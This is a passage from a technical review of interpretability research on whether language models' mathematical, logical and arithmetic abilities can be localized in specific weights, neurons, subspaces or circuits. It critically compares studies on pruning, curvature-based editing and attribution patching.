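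In absolute terms, the GSM8K gains are three to six percentage points, or 6 to 12 more correct answers out of 200. Christ and colleagues also reported the best of several multipliers and cut-offs, and multiplying random weights sometimes helped too, so some of the gain may be luck. When Shomali and colleagues repeated the test in English, Llama 3.2 1B gained at most 9.7%, which is about seven problems. The two larger models changed by −1.4% to +2.4%.

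In the problems that the models newly solved with the larger weights, the reasoning usually stayed the same and the model corrected an arithmetic slip. In one case, it had the right plan for finding the cost of some pastries but gave 204 + 160 + 330 as 734. After the change, it gave 694. Some of these weights therefore appear to help with calculation, but the gains are little evidence that the weights determine which steps the model takes.

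### Neurons that are stable but not selective

A list of neurons can be very stable without being specific to mathematics. In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond consistently to a whole dataset instead of a single fact. They scored each neuron by raising its activation in steps from zero to its usual value and measuring how strongly the probability of the correct text depended on it. They kept the neurons whose scores were far from the average and called them capability neurons. In Llama 2 7B, this selected 0.14% of the MLP neurons for GSM8K, and lists from two halves of the dataset overlapped by 96.4%.

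Huang and colleagues then set the neurons found with one dataset to zero and tested the model on others. Emotion asks for the feeling expressed in a text, IMDb consists of film reviews, and Code25K contains pieces of code. The table gives the change in percentage points for Llama 2 7B:

| Neurons found with | Emotion | IMDb | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −16 | −37 | −4.2 |
| Emotion | −14 | −36 | −5.8 |
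| Code25K | −16 | −2.6 | −8 |

The neurons found with word problems mattered at least as much for recognizing emotions as the neurons found with Emotion. Huang and colleagues attribute the overlap to both tasks needing reading comprehension, and describe the neurons as serving a collection of capabilities. This is reasonable, but it means that the GSM8K neurons are not specific to mathematics. Huang and colleagues did not subtract the neurons that other tasks use. Christ and colleagues' list of weights was not specific to mathematics without subtraction either, so subtraction probably matters more for selectivity than the choice between neurons and weights.

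The experiment can't show that the neurons are necessary for mathematics, because the intact model already scored 0% on GSM8K and its score could not fall. Zhang and colleagues measured 14.6% for Llama 2 7B, so the 0% may come partly from the test set-up.

The results after training are more informative. Huang and colleagues trained only the GSM8K neurons for ten rounds, and the model reached 25.8%. Training the same number of random neurons gave 5.3%, so the selected neurons are a good place to add the skill. But when they set the selected neurons to zero and trained all the others, the model still reached 25.1%. In GPT-J, with a looser threshold, training the others this way gave 32.0%, compared with 27.4% for training only the selected neurons. The rest of the network can evidently learn to solve these problems without the selected neurons.

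Christ and colleagues did not retrain their models after deleting weights. Their result shows that the models relied on those weights when tested, but a short period of training might restore the skill through other weights.

### A selective part with no place of its own

Christ and colleagues counted the math-specific weights in the layers of Llama 3.2 1B and found roughly the same number in each. They conclude that mathematical reasoning is spread across the model's layers rather than concentrated in a few.

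Some of this evenness comes from the method. MathNeuro takes the top K% within each layer, so layers of the same size contribute the same number of candidates. Only the subtraction can make the final numbers differ, so an even count means that mathematics and other text share a similar proportion of important weights in every layer. Ranking weights across the whole model might have shown a less even spread.

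The same number of math-specific weights can also have a larger effect in some layers than in others. Nepal and colleagues found that removing a few particular layers hurt mathematics far more than removing others, which is compatible with the even count if the math-specific weights in those layers have larger effects. Deleting the selected weights one layer at a time would test this.

MathNeuro is good evidence that a set of weights can be fairly selective for mathematics without being grouped together in the model. Suppose a neuron responds both to numbers ending in 8 and to the names of rivers, and receives information about digits and names through different groups of weights. Deleting the weights that carry information about digits stops the neuron from responding to the numbers but leaves its response to rivers intact. Repeating this in thousands of neurons across all the layers could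 remove much of a model's mathematics without removing any whole neuron or attention head. If the superposition hypothesis is right, some skills may be separable only at the level of individual weights.

No small group of the math-specific weights seems to be decisive. Shomali and colleagues deleted random fractions of these weights, drawing three samples for each fraction. The loss on GSM8K grew roughly in proportion to the number deleted and varied little between draws. If a handful of weights caused most of the loss, it would have jumped whenever a draw included them. This differs from the attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, where two of the five account for most of the loss.

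Scattered weights are harder to extract than to delete. If only the 1.5 to 1.8% that MathNeuro selects were kept, the example neuron would still have its information about digits. But the subtraction removes shared weights, which may include those that produce this information in earlier layers and those that pass on the neuron's output. The scores would also no longer be valid, because each one depends on the input that a weight receives while the rest of the model is running. Christ and colleagues did not test the selected weights on their own or claim that they would be sufficient.

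A more plausible starting point for a math-only model is the full mathematics list, before the subtraction. For Llama 3.2 1B, this would mean keeping the top 15% of weights in each layer and deleting the rest, which would probably require a lot of retraining. But more than four fifths of the kept weights are also in the top 15% for MMLU or RACE. The smaller model would keep most of the weights that matter for general text, so it might not be limited to mathematics, even if it could still solve word problems.

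## Calculation and logic come apart in two experiments

A lower GSM8K score doesn't show whether a model has become worse at inference or at calculation. Two experiments impaired these abilities separately. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited a model's weights, which damaged its arithmetic but left its scores on most logic tests nearly unchanged. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) got roughly the opposite result in *Logical subspace in LLMs*. After they removed one or two dimensions from the residual stream at a single layer, their models could no longer correctly classify simple arguments as valid or invalid, but could still multiply.

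### Weight directions that many texts share

Merullo and colleagues wanted to stop models from reciting passages memorized in training, and the effect on arithmetic was a by-product. Their method relies on loss curvature. The loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. A direction in weight space is a way of changing many weights together in fixed proportions. Curvature is high in a direction if a small step along it makes the loss rise steeply, and low if the loss hardly changes.

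For a single memorized passage, some directions have very high curvature, because even a slight change to the weights involved disrupts the recitation. Averaged over many texts, the curvature of these directions is low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in a million and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every text. Their averages are 0.0001 and 1. Ranking directions by average curvature therefore puts those that many texts share at the top and those used for memorized passages near the bottom, together with any others the model seldom uses.

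The full curvature of a model with seven billion weights would be a table with seven billion rows and columns, which is far too large to calculate. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two much smaller tables for each weight matrix W:

curvature of W ≈ G ⊗ A, where A = average of a·aᵀ and G = average of g·gᵀ

Here a is the vector that enters the matrix, and g is the gradient at the matrix's output, which measures how the loss would change with a small change in each output. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies the whole of A. The averages cover about 20 million tokens of text from the model's training mix.

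A and G each have a set of perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, and each eigenvector has an eigenvalue, which measures how strong the inputs or gradients are along it. Pairing an eigenvector uᵢ of G with an eigenvector vⱼ of A gives one component of the weight matrix, which reads from vⱼ and writes to uᵢ. The product of the two eigenvalues is the component's curvature mass. The edit keeps the components with the largest mass until they add up to a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest:

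new W = Σ over kept pairs of (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) · uᵢvⱼᵀ

If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 for G and 3 and 1 for A, the four components have masses of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Keeping 60% of the total leaves only the first component, since 12 is 60% of 20.

Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, a model with 32 layers and public training data. They searched many combinations of layers and thresholds for the one that best suppressed memorized text without doing much other harm, and chose to keep 60% of the mass in layers 23, 24 and 25. In those layers, they edited only the two MLP matrices that hold the neurons' incoming weights, leaving all attention heads and the other 29 layers unchanged.

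Average curvature can also separate shared from memorized content in very different networks. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) calculated the curvature exactly for an image classifier that they had forced to memorize 500 images of random noise. When they kept only the top 45 or so directions in the first layer, accuracy on real photographs stayed close to its maximum, but the network got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, however, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions. In a second classifier, which had memorized mislabelled photographs, the separation in a late layer was clear when they computed the curvature from correctly labelled photographs only, and weaker when they included the mislabelled ones. The content that this kind of edit removes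 therefore depends on the layer and on the data used to compute the average curvature.

### What the edited model could still do

The table gives the edited model's scores as a share of its scores before the edit. In an open-book test, the prompt contains the information needed for the answer, while in a closed-book test the model has to recall it from training.

| Kind of task | Share of original score |
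|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The curvature edit lowered the GSM8K score from 67.5% to 44.7%. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because an older method harmed the prediction of ordinary text slightly more but lowered the score only to 61.0%. That method, BalancedSubnet, which Merullo and colleagues also tested, learns which individual weights to switch off so that a model forgets given passages. It raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each next token, from 19.0 to 23.6, while the curvature edit raised it to 22.8.

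BigBench-Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tests, gives a more detailed picture. These are some of its results, with the score that guessing would achieve where the test offers a fixed set of answers:

| Test | Intact | Edited | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | |
| Counting objects in a list | 62.4% | 39.6% | |
| Checking whether a walk ends where it began | 70.8% | 62.4% | 50% |
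| Evaluating Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 50% |
| Working out who tells the truth | 82.4% | 82.8% | 50% |
| Ordering five objects from clues | 40.4% | 40.4% | 20% |
| Tracking five swapped objects | 20.4% | 19.2% | 20% |
| Recognizing formal fallacies | 54.0% | 52.0% | 50% |

The first three rows show the largest losses in the collection, all on tests that involve counting or adding. The score for multi-step arithmetic fell to only 40% of its original value, well below the range for mathematics in the first table. BalancedSubnet lowered that score by just two points, to 27.2%, although it also did badly at counting objects.

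The evidence that logic survives the edit is weaker than a range of 95 to 106% suggests. Before the edit, the model scored close to chance on formal fallacies and on tracking five objects, so it had almost no skill to lose there. Formal fallacies is also the test most like the arguments that Kean and Boix-Adsera used. The useful evidence comes from tests such as Boolean expressions, truth-telling and ordering objects, where the model did much better than chance before the edit and just as well after it.

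In one of the printed solutions, the edited model calculates wrongly but still reasons correctly. In the problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. In identical words, both versions of the model correctly found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then wrote 20 + 80 + 160. The intact model gave 260 and the edited one gave 220. Goodfire, the company where the researchers work, concludes from this and similar examples that arithmetic errors probably account for most of the drop in mathematics, in an explainer for general readers titled *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*. The losses on BigBench-Hard fit that conclusion. But Merullo and colleagues note that other pairs of solutions differ more, and they don't report how many failures came from arithmetic. Sorting a sample of failed solutions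 by type of error, as Qu and Gomes did for planning heads, would have tested the conclusion directly.

A second printed example, meant to show better reasoning after the edit, is less convincing. The edited model correctly evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as false and the intact model did not, but both wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. The edited model then joined this result to the final "False" with "and" instead of "or". This happened to give the correct answer, although the grouping breaks the order of operations the model had just written down. The gain on Boolean expressions is 12 of 250 questions, and some of it may be similar luck.

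### Why arithmetic suffers along with facts

The edit also damaged factual knowledge, especially of rare facts. Accuracy at naming a country's largest city hardly changed, while accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value. Average curvature would predict this pattern, since many more texts draw on well-known facts than on obscure ones.

Arithmetic could be vulnerable for the same reason without being memorized. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B fires for results between 150 and 180. This narrow rule can apply to many sums that the model has never seen, but few texts contain sums in that range. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that low-curvature directions might hold precise structure of the kind that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. Their result shows that arithmetic relies on weight directions that ordinary text seldom uses, but it doesn't show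 whether the model looks sums up or computes them.

Arithmetic's low rank is therefore partly a result of the text used to compute the averages. If most of those 20 million tokens had been calculations, the directions for adding would have served many examples and might have ranked near the top. Someone who wants to extract mathematics could try computing the curvature from mathematical text and keeping the top components. Merullo and colleagues did not try this, and the top components would still include those that mathematical text shares with all other text.

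Another study groups mathematics with reasoning rather than memory, but its result may be compatible with the previous one. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) averaged the residual stream over questions that need reasoning and over questions that need memory, and took the difference. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of question in four families of models, including OLMo-2 7B, and GSM8K problems fell on the reasoning side. But the researchers had put GSM8K in the reasoning group themselves, and they measured the stream at the end of the question, before the model had written any of its answer. The direction reflects the kind of problem the model has read. A model may well treat the sheep problem as reasoning at that point and still need rarely used weights to calculate 20 + 80 + 160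 several lines later.

### One or two dimensions for a valid argument

Kean and Boix-Adsera took their idea from brain research. Kean and others had reported a network in the human brain that specializes in formal reasoning and is separate from the language network, and the two researchers looked for something similar in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B. Their test consists of short arguments with a rule, a fact and a conclusion. With the rule "If the cube is little, then it is yellow", the four basic forms are:

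| Form | Fact | Conclusion | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The cube is little | The cube is yellow | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | The cube is not little | The cube is not yellow | No |
| Affirming the consequent | The cube is yellow | The cube is little | No |
| Modus tollens | The cube is not yellow | The cube is not little | Yes |

The model answers 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't. The full set of 10,720 arguments varies the objects, wording and use of negation. About half contain invented words, so that knowledge of the world can't help.

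They then searched for a minimal viable subspace. A subspace of the residual stream is a set of directions, and its rank is the number of independent directions in it. The stream in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 dimensions. To keep only a subspace of rank k, they replaced the stream h at every token position of one layer with

μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

where μ is the average stream over neutral text and the k columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. The formula measures how far h is from the average, keeps the part of that difference that lies in the subspace, and discards the rest. With three dimensions, μ = (10, 10, 10), h = (13, 14, 12) and a subspace that consists of the first dimension, keeping the subspace gives (13, 10, 10). Removing it means replacing UUᵀ with I − UUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and gives (10, 14, 12).

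For each layer and rank they tested, they adjusted U over 1,600 training steps to minimize

average over prompts of KL(intact model's probabilities ‖ probabilities after keeping only U)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero when they are identical. The search never uses the correct answers, only the answers the intact model would have given. To compare ranks, Kean and Boix-Adsera calculated how much of the model's advantage over guessing survives:

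recovery = (accuracy with only U − chance) ÷ (intact accuracy − chance)

The smallest sufficient rank at a layer is the lowest rank whose recovery reaches a chosen threshold. It is an upper limit on the rank needed, because the search can miss a smaller subspace that would also work. In Qwen, one coordinate accounts for 99.98% of the stream's variation from layer 6 onwards, and the search stalled in layers 6 to 14 until the researchers fixed a few coordinates in advance.

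The sufficient rank fell sharply with depth. Two dimensions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen's 36 layers, and one was enough at layer 21 of Gemma's 48. With everything else at that layer set to its average, the two models together still judged 96% to 99% of arguments correctly on three test sets: one with new content, one with new wordings and one with invented words. The intact models scored 97% to 99%. Keeping only these dimensions reduced the models to chance or below on factual questions, remembering a list of words, one-digit multiplication and naming the ink colour of a printed colour word.

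Removing the same dimensions lowered accuracy on the arguments to between 50% and 51%, which is no better than guessing. It hardly changed the scores on those other tasks or the models' predictions for ordinary Wikipedia text.

### A verdict or the reasoning behind it

Kean and Boix-Adsera describe the subspace as evidence of specialized machinery that is necessary and sufficient for logical inference. The evidence for necessity is good, at least for these arguments. Sufficiency is a much stronger claim, and the experiment supports only a weak version of it, because every layer before the projection ran intact. Those layers may already have computed whether the argument is valid by layer 22. In that case, the two dimensions only have to carry the result to the output, and one number is enough to distinguish valid from invalid.

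The researchers' measurements fit this reading. They trained simple classifiers on the stream to predict whether an argument was valid, and in Qwen these became nearly perfect by layer 21, one layer before the projection. The fall in rank with depth also makes sense if early layers still need the rule, the fact and the conclusion, while later layers need only the result. The evidence from Gemma is less clear, because its classifiers became nearly perfect only at layer 24, three layers after the projection. Since the projection leaves one number at every token position, Gemma's later layers might still have combined a few of those numbers to produce the verdict.

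Other studies also find that models represent a verdict simply but reach it through more complex computation. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found a direction for validity by subtracting the average residual stream for arguments a model had classified as invalid from the average for those it had classified as valid. In the late layers of Qwen2.5-32B, adding or subtracting this direction reversed nearly all of the model's judgements. In early layers it reversed almost none, as we would expect if the model had not yet computed a judgement there.

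The inference itself seems to involve many components. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) traces syllogisms through several stages. Early layers tend to repeat the first premise, and later attention heads detect the term that both premises share, suppress it and pass the remaining term to the last position. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of removing between 8 and 64 heads with particular roles, such as retrieving facts from the prompt. In Qwen3, this lowered accuracy far more than removing heads without such a role. The test worked less well in Llama 3.1, where the roles did not separate cleanly, and in Mistral, where removing heads without a role also lowered accuracy a lot.

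Kean and Boix-Adsera also checked whether the subspace only controls the choice between writing "1" and "2". They asked the same factual questions with the labels 1 and 2 and with the labels A and B. In the last layer they tested in Qwen, removing the subspace reduced accuracy on the 1/2 version to zero and left the A/B version unharmed, so the subspace does control the label there. At layers 22 and 21, the model could still answer the 1/2 version after the removal, so the label can't explain the main result.

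The subspace might carry a general judgement of whether a sentence is right, and this is harder to rule out. Bertolazzi and colleagues found a similar direction for whether a statement is true in the real world. The two directions had a similarity of between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means identical, and adding either one influenced the other kind of judgement. Marking plain statements as true or false would have been a closer control than choosing the better of two answers to a factual question, which isn't quite the same as judging a single statement.

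The results on multi-step deduction are another reason for caution. Kean and Boix-Adsera gave the models statements about invented categories, such as "All blints are snicks", and asked whether a named individual belonged to one of the categories. Both interventions lowered the scores. The subspace therefore seems to matter for longer deductions, but it isn't sufficient, even with all the earlier layers intact. Three of the 59 sets of factual questions cover logic, but the reported accuracy is an average over all 59, so it doesn't show whether the damage extends to other kinds of logical problem.

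### How far to trust a fitted subspace

A subspace trained to have an effect can have an unnatural one. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied experiments that copy part of a model's state from one prompt into another. Copying only the directions trained to change the answer as much as possible often changed it more than copying the whole state did. In a small Qwen model, copying one direction just before the output had three times the effect of copying the whole state. Most of this excess disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the whole state's effect. Kean and Boix-Adsera's search also has a fixed target, the intact model's own probabilities, so this distortion is less of a concern there.

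A different problem could affect both of their tests. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows with a small network that a subspace can control the output through a pathway that the network normally leaves unused. The network has three hidden neurons. The first and third are equal to the input x, the second is always zero, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The normal calculation thus runs entirely through the third neuron. Now take the direction halfway between the first two neurons:

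| State | Neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | (x, 0, x) | x |
| Only the direction kept | (x/2, x/2, 0) | x |
| The direction removed | (x/2, −x/2, x) | 0 |

The direction looks both sufficient and necessary, although the intact network does the computation elsewhere. The 2023 paper recommends separating the part of a direction that affects later layers from the part that doesn't, and checking whether the first part normally varies at all. Kean and Boix-Adsera do not report such a check. Their conclusion still has some independent support from Bertolazzi and colleagues, who computed a validity direction from simple averages rather than training it to affect the output. But that direction comes from different arguments and partly from different models, so it can't confirm that Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B normally use the fitted dimensions.

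### Two halves of a double dissociation

Together, the two experiments resemble a double dissociation. Damaging rarely used weight directions impaired arithmetic but mostly spared logic, while damaging one or two dimensions of the stream impaired logic but spared arithmetic. This makes it more likely that a model's abilities to calculate and to judge an argument depend on partly different mechanisms.

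A proper double dissociation would come from one model given the same tests, but these two experiments differ in almost every way. Merullo and colleagues permanently changed weights in OLMo-2 7B, which could barely recognize formal fallacies even before the change. Kean and Boix-Adsera changed activations in two newer models that judge short arguments almost perfectly. OLMo-2 could write out its reasoning, while the newer models had to answer immediately with a single digit.

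The arithmetic differs too. Kean and Boix-Adsera could use only one-digit products such as 4 × 9, because Qwen got only half of the two-digit ones right. A model can recall 4 × 9 as a fact, so its correct answers after the logic subspace is removed show little about calculations with several steps. A more informative test would remove the logic subspace while a model solves GSM8K problems, and check separately whether it still chooses the right steps and whether it still calculates correctly.

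The position of the edit may partly explain the first result. In the models Kean and Boix-Adsera studied, the validity of an argument could be read from layers 50% to 60% of the way through the model. Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2 about three quarters of the way through. If OLMo-2 computes simple inferences at a similar depth to those models, logic may have survived mainly because the edit came too late to disrupt it. The edit would be more likely to disrupt arithmetic, since in Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers, the MLPs that produce the answers to sums run from about layer 16 to the end.

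Merullo and colleagues found some evidence that layer position alone doesn't explain the difference. Within the three edited layers, they measured how strongly inputs from different tasks activate the components at the top and bottom of the curvature ranking. Simple sums activated the bottom components relatively strongly, while Boolean expressions produced activations much closer to those of ordinary text. The two kinds of task therefore use different components even in the same layers. Making the same edit in earlier layers and retesting logic would show how much of the difference comes from layer position.

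Neither experiment isolates the kind of reasoning that a prover needs. The logic subspace has no weights of its own to cut out, and it can't by itself replace the layers that work out the verdict. The curvature edit leaves a working model that can still do logic, but it is still a general model, only worse at arithmetic and obscure facts. The edited OLMo-2 kept 97% of its score on commonsense questions and answered slightly more psychology questions correctly than before.

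## Comparing mathematics with language, code and other reasoning

The experiments on calculation and logic used different models and methods. Han and colleagues instead used one method to compare 46 tasks within the same models. They studied six models from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and sorted the tasks into four domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Example | Answer |
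|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | The actresses … | stand |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 = | 3 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A heavy iron chain falls into a swimming pool | sinks |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali just won the competition. How does Ali feel? | joyful |

The domains come from brain research. Arithmetic, logic and computer code belong to the formal reasoning domain because in people they activate the same brain regions, which neuroscientists call the multiple demand network. The results for formal reasoning therefore cover nine arithmetic tasks, four logic tasks, and seven tasks with code or simple algorithms such as sorting numbers.

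### Estimating the effect of every neuron

One of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, has about 1.8 million MLP neurons, so changing them one at a time would take about 1.8 million runs for every problem. Han and colleagues instead used attribution patching, which estimates each neuron's effect, all at once. It takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the procedure that calculates gradients during training.

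Each problem comes with a near-identical alternative that has a different answer, such as 86 + 15 = 101 and 86 + 16 = 102. The model processes both, and each neuron gets the score

score = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for 101 over 102 would grow if the neuron's activation rose slightly. Here are three invented neurons:

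| Neuron | Activation on 86 + 15 | Activation on 86 + 16 | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |

Neuron A responds to the difference between the two sums and affects the answer. Neuron B responds to the difference, but nothing later in the model uses its output to choose between 101 and 102. Neuron C affects the answer but behaves the same way on both sums, so it scores zero.

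The score is approximate because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while going from one sum to the other can change an activation a lot. The estimate is exact only if the model's preference changes linearly between the two sums, so Han and colleagues also replaced activations directly to check the results.

They scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, and used only problems where the model got both versions right. For each task, they summed each neuron's scores over all the problems, usually about a thousand, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

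### How much the lists of neurons overlap

The average overlap between two tasks, as a share of their combined list, was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For formal reasoning, the figures were 14.2% and 3.1%.

This is a clear difference, but the lists within a domain are far from identical. An overlap of 14.2% means that two formal tasks share about a quarter of their neurons, while an overlap of 3.1% means that a formal task and a grammar task, for example, share about 6%. Even the 3.1% overlap is far above chance, because two random lists of this length would overlap by only 0.05%. The neurons for different domains are also mostly in the same middle and late layers, so removing whole layers would not separate them.

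The separation is strongest among the highest-scoring neurons. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the average overlap was 14.1% within a domain and 10.2% across domains. Larger sets always overlap more, but chance alone would produce only about 2.6%. So apart from a small, fairly specialized group at the top, many neurons that help with one kind of task also help with the others.

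The lists might overlap within a domain only because the questions use similar words. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters that can do the language tasks but not the reasoning. It got both versions right for 77% of the language pairs, but only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. Random answers would score 25%. GPT-2 scores lower than that on the reasoning pairs because it tends to choose the same answer for both versions.

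In GPT-2, the overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the six large models. Without the language tasks, its ratio fell to 1.6. The wording of the questions is therefore not enough to produce the grouping in every model. But GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models, and a larger model that couldn't reason might still group questions by topic more sharply.

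Han and colleagues also measured directly how similar the questions were. Grouping the tasks by this similarity matched the four domains much less well than grouping them by neurons. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the best of the four similarity measures scored 0.39, while the neurons scored 0.78. These checks covered the questions but not the answers. Most of the formal tasks have a number as their answer, and no task in the other domains does. Some of the shared neurons may therefore make the model more likely to output numbers in general, whatever reasoning led to them.

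### Damage within and across domains

Han and colleagues then tested whether the neurons found with one task matter for another. While the model solved a problem such as 86 + 15, they took the neurons they had found with, for example, simple equations, and gave those neurons the activations they have on 86 + 16. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The table gives the average losses in points for each domain:

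| Domain | Its neurons changed, other tasks in the domain | Its neurons changed, tasks outside the domain | Outside neurons changed, tasks in the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The experiments on calculation and logic suggested this double dissociation but could not establish it. Changing the neurons for other domains hardly affects formal reasoning, so it can't simply be more fragile than the rest. All six models show the pattern, though it is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference was not statistically significant.

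The size of the losses is harder to interpret. Giving neurons their activations from 86 + 16 does more than take information away, because it pushes the model towards 102. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with two methods that have no such bias:

| What replaces the activations of the formal-reasoning neurons | Other formal tasks | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from the alternative problem | 32.9 | 2.7 |
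| Average activations | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Zero | 6.2 | 0.7 |

The neurons are about equally selective under all three methods, with losses 9 to 13 times as large inside the domain as outside it. But when the neurons are averaged or zeroed, the loss on other formal tasks is only about a fifth to a quarter as large as under the third method. Deleting the neurons that matter most for one formal task therefore leaves most of the model's ability on the others intact. The experiment is good evidence that the neurons are selective, but much weaker evidence that they are necessary.

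Changing more neurons does more damage, but the damage is less selective. Replacing the activations of the top 5% of neurons with those from the alternative problem lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them.

The experiment also leaves out much of what earlier studies found important for mathematics. Han and colleagues examined only MLP neurons, so they could not have found the attention heads that fetch the numbers. They looked only at the last position in the prompt, so they missed neurons that process each number where it first appears. Because the model had to answer immediately, the results don't cover how it plans a written solution.

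### How far arithmetic separates from code

Han and colleagues report that mathematics and code share substantially more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning do. Their supplement breaks the results down by model and domain but gives no separate figure for the overlap between arithmetic and code.

The 14.2% average overlap for formal reasoning can't fill this gap, because pairs of similar tasks could account for most of it. The 20 formal tasks make 190 pairs. In 63 of these, both tasks are of the same kind, such as two arithmetic tasks, and the other 127 mix arithmetic, logic and code. Even if the mixed pairs overlapped by only 3.1%, the same as tasks from different domains, an overlap of about 37% in the same-kind pairs would bring the average to 14.2%. That is high but possible, since Nikankin and colleagues found an average overlap of 54% between the neurons for different operators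 in Llama 3 8B.

But such a complete separation is unlikely. When Han and colleagues had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups by their overlaps alone, the groups largely matched the four domains. If arithmetic had no special connection to code, the algorithm should have split the formal tasks across groups.

The connection may exist partly because several of the code tasks involve arithmetic. In one, the model has to work out what a short Python function returns when it multiplies 4 by 4 and adds 3. In another, the function multiplies numbers in a loop. Other code tasks, such as picking the fifth word from a list of fruits, need no calculation. Comparing arithmetic with only the tasks that need no calculation would show whether the shared neurons do something for code beyond calculating.

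Two abilities in the same group can still be separable. Removing Kean and Boix-Adsera's logic subspace left one-digit multiplication intact, and Bair and colleagues' lists of attention heads for mathematics and for programming in Llama 3.1 8B had no heads in common.

Some overlap between mathematics and code would be useful in a model that writes proofs in Lean, but less desirable for someone who wants a narrow model for safety reasons. If the same neurons serve both abilities, a model extracted for mathematics might still be able to write other programs.

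### The same sums in different notation

Han and colleagues could not fully separate the kind of reasoning from the kind of text, because arithmetic questions are full of numbers and grammar questions are not. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, designed ten tasks to vary the two independently. Six of them are:

| Task | Question | Answer |
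|---|---|---|
| Calculating in digits | 2 * 1 + 3 = | 5 |
| Calculating in words | two times one plus three equals | five |
| Spelling out | The spelled-out form of 2 * 1 + 3 = | two times one plus three |
| Parsing an expression | The first term to calculate in 6 + 2 * 5 | 2 * 5 |
| Parsing a sentence | The head word of the lowest constituent of "many students study" | students |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |

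The other four tasks are turning words back into digits, solving word problems, choosing "he" or "she", and naming the category of a list of words. If circuits depend on the text, the circuit for calculating in digits should resemble the one for spelling out an expression in words, since both tasks start from the same expression. If circuits depend on the operation, the digit circuit should resemble the one for calculating in words.

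Kisako and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They built circuits from edges, the connections that carry the output of one attention head or MLP block to a later one. They scored the edges with a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points between the original and the alternative problem, so it relies less on the straight-line assumption. For each task, they kept the 2.5% of edges with the largest effects.

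They then measured how well the circuit found with one task performs another. The edges in the circuit carry activity from the original problem, and all the others carry activity from the alternative. The measure is

faithfulness = (lead with the circuit − lead on the alternative) ÷ (lead on the original − lead on the alternative)

The lead is the score of the original answer minus the score of the alternative answer. If the lead is 4 on the original problem, −4 on the alternative and 2 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (2 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4), or 0.75. A value of 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference for the right answer, and 0 means that the model behaves as if it had read only the alternative. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B:

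| Circuit found with | Calculating in digits | Calculating in words | Spelling out | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Calculating in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

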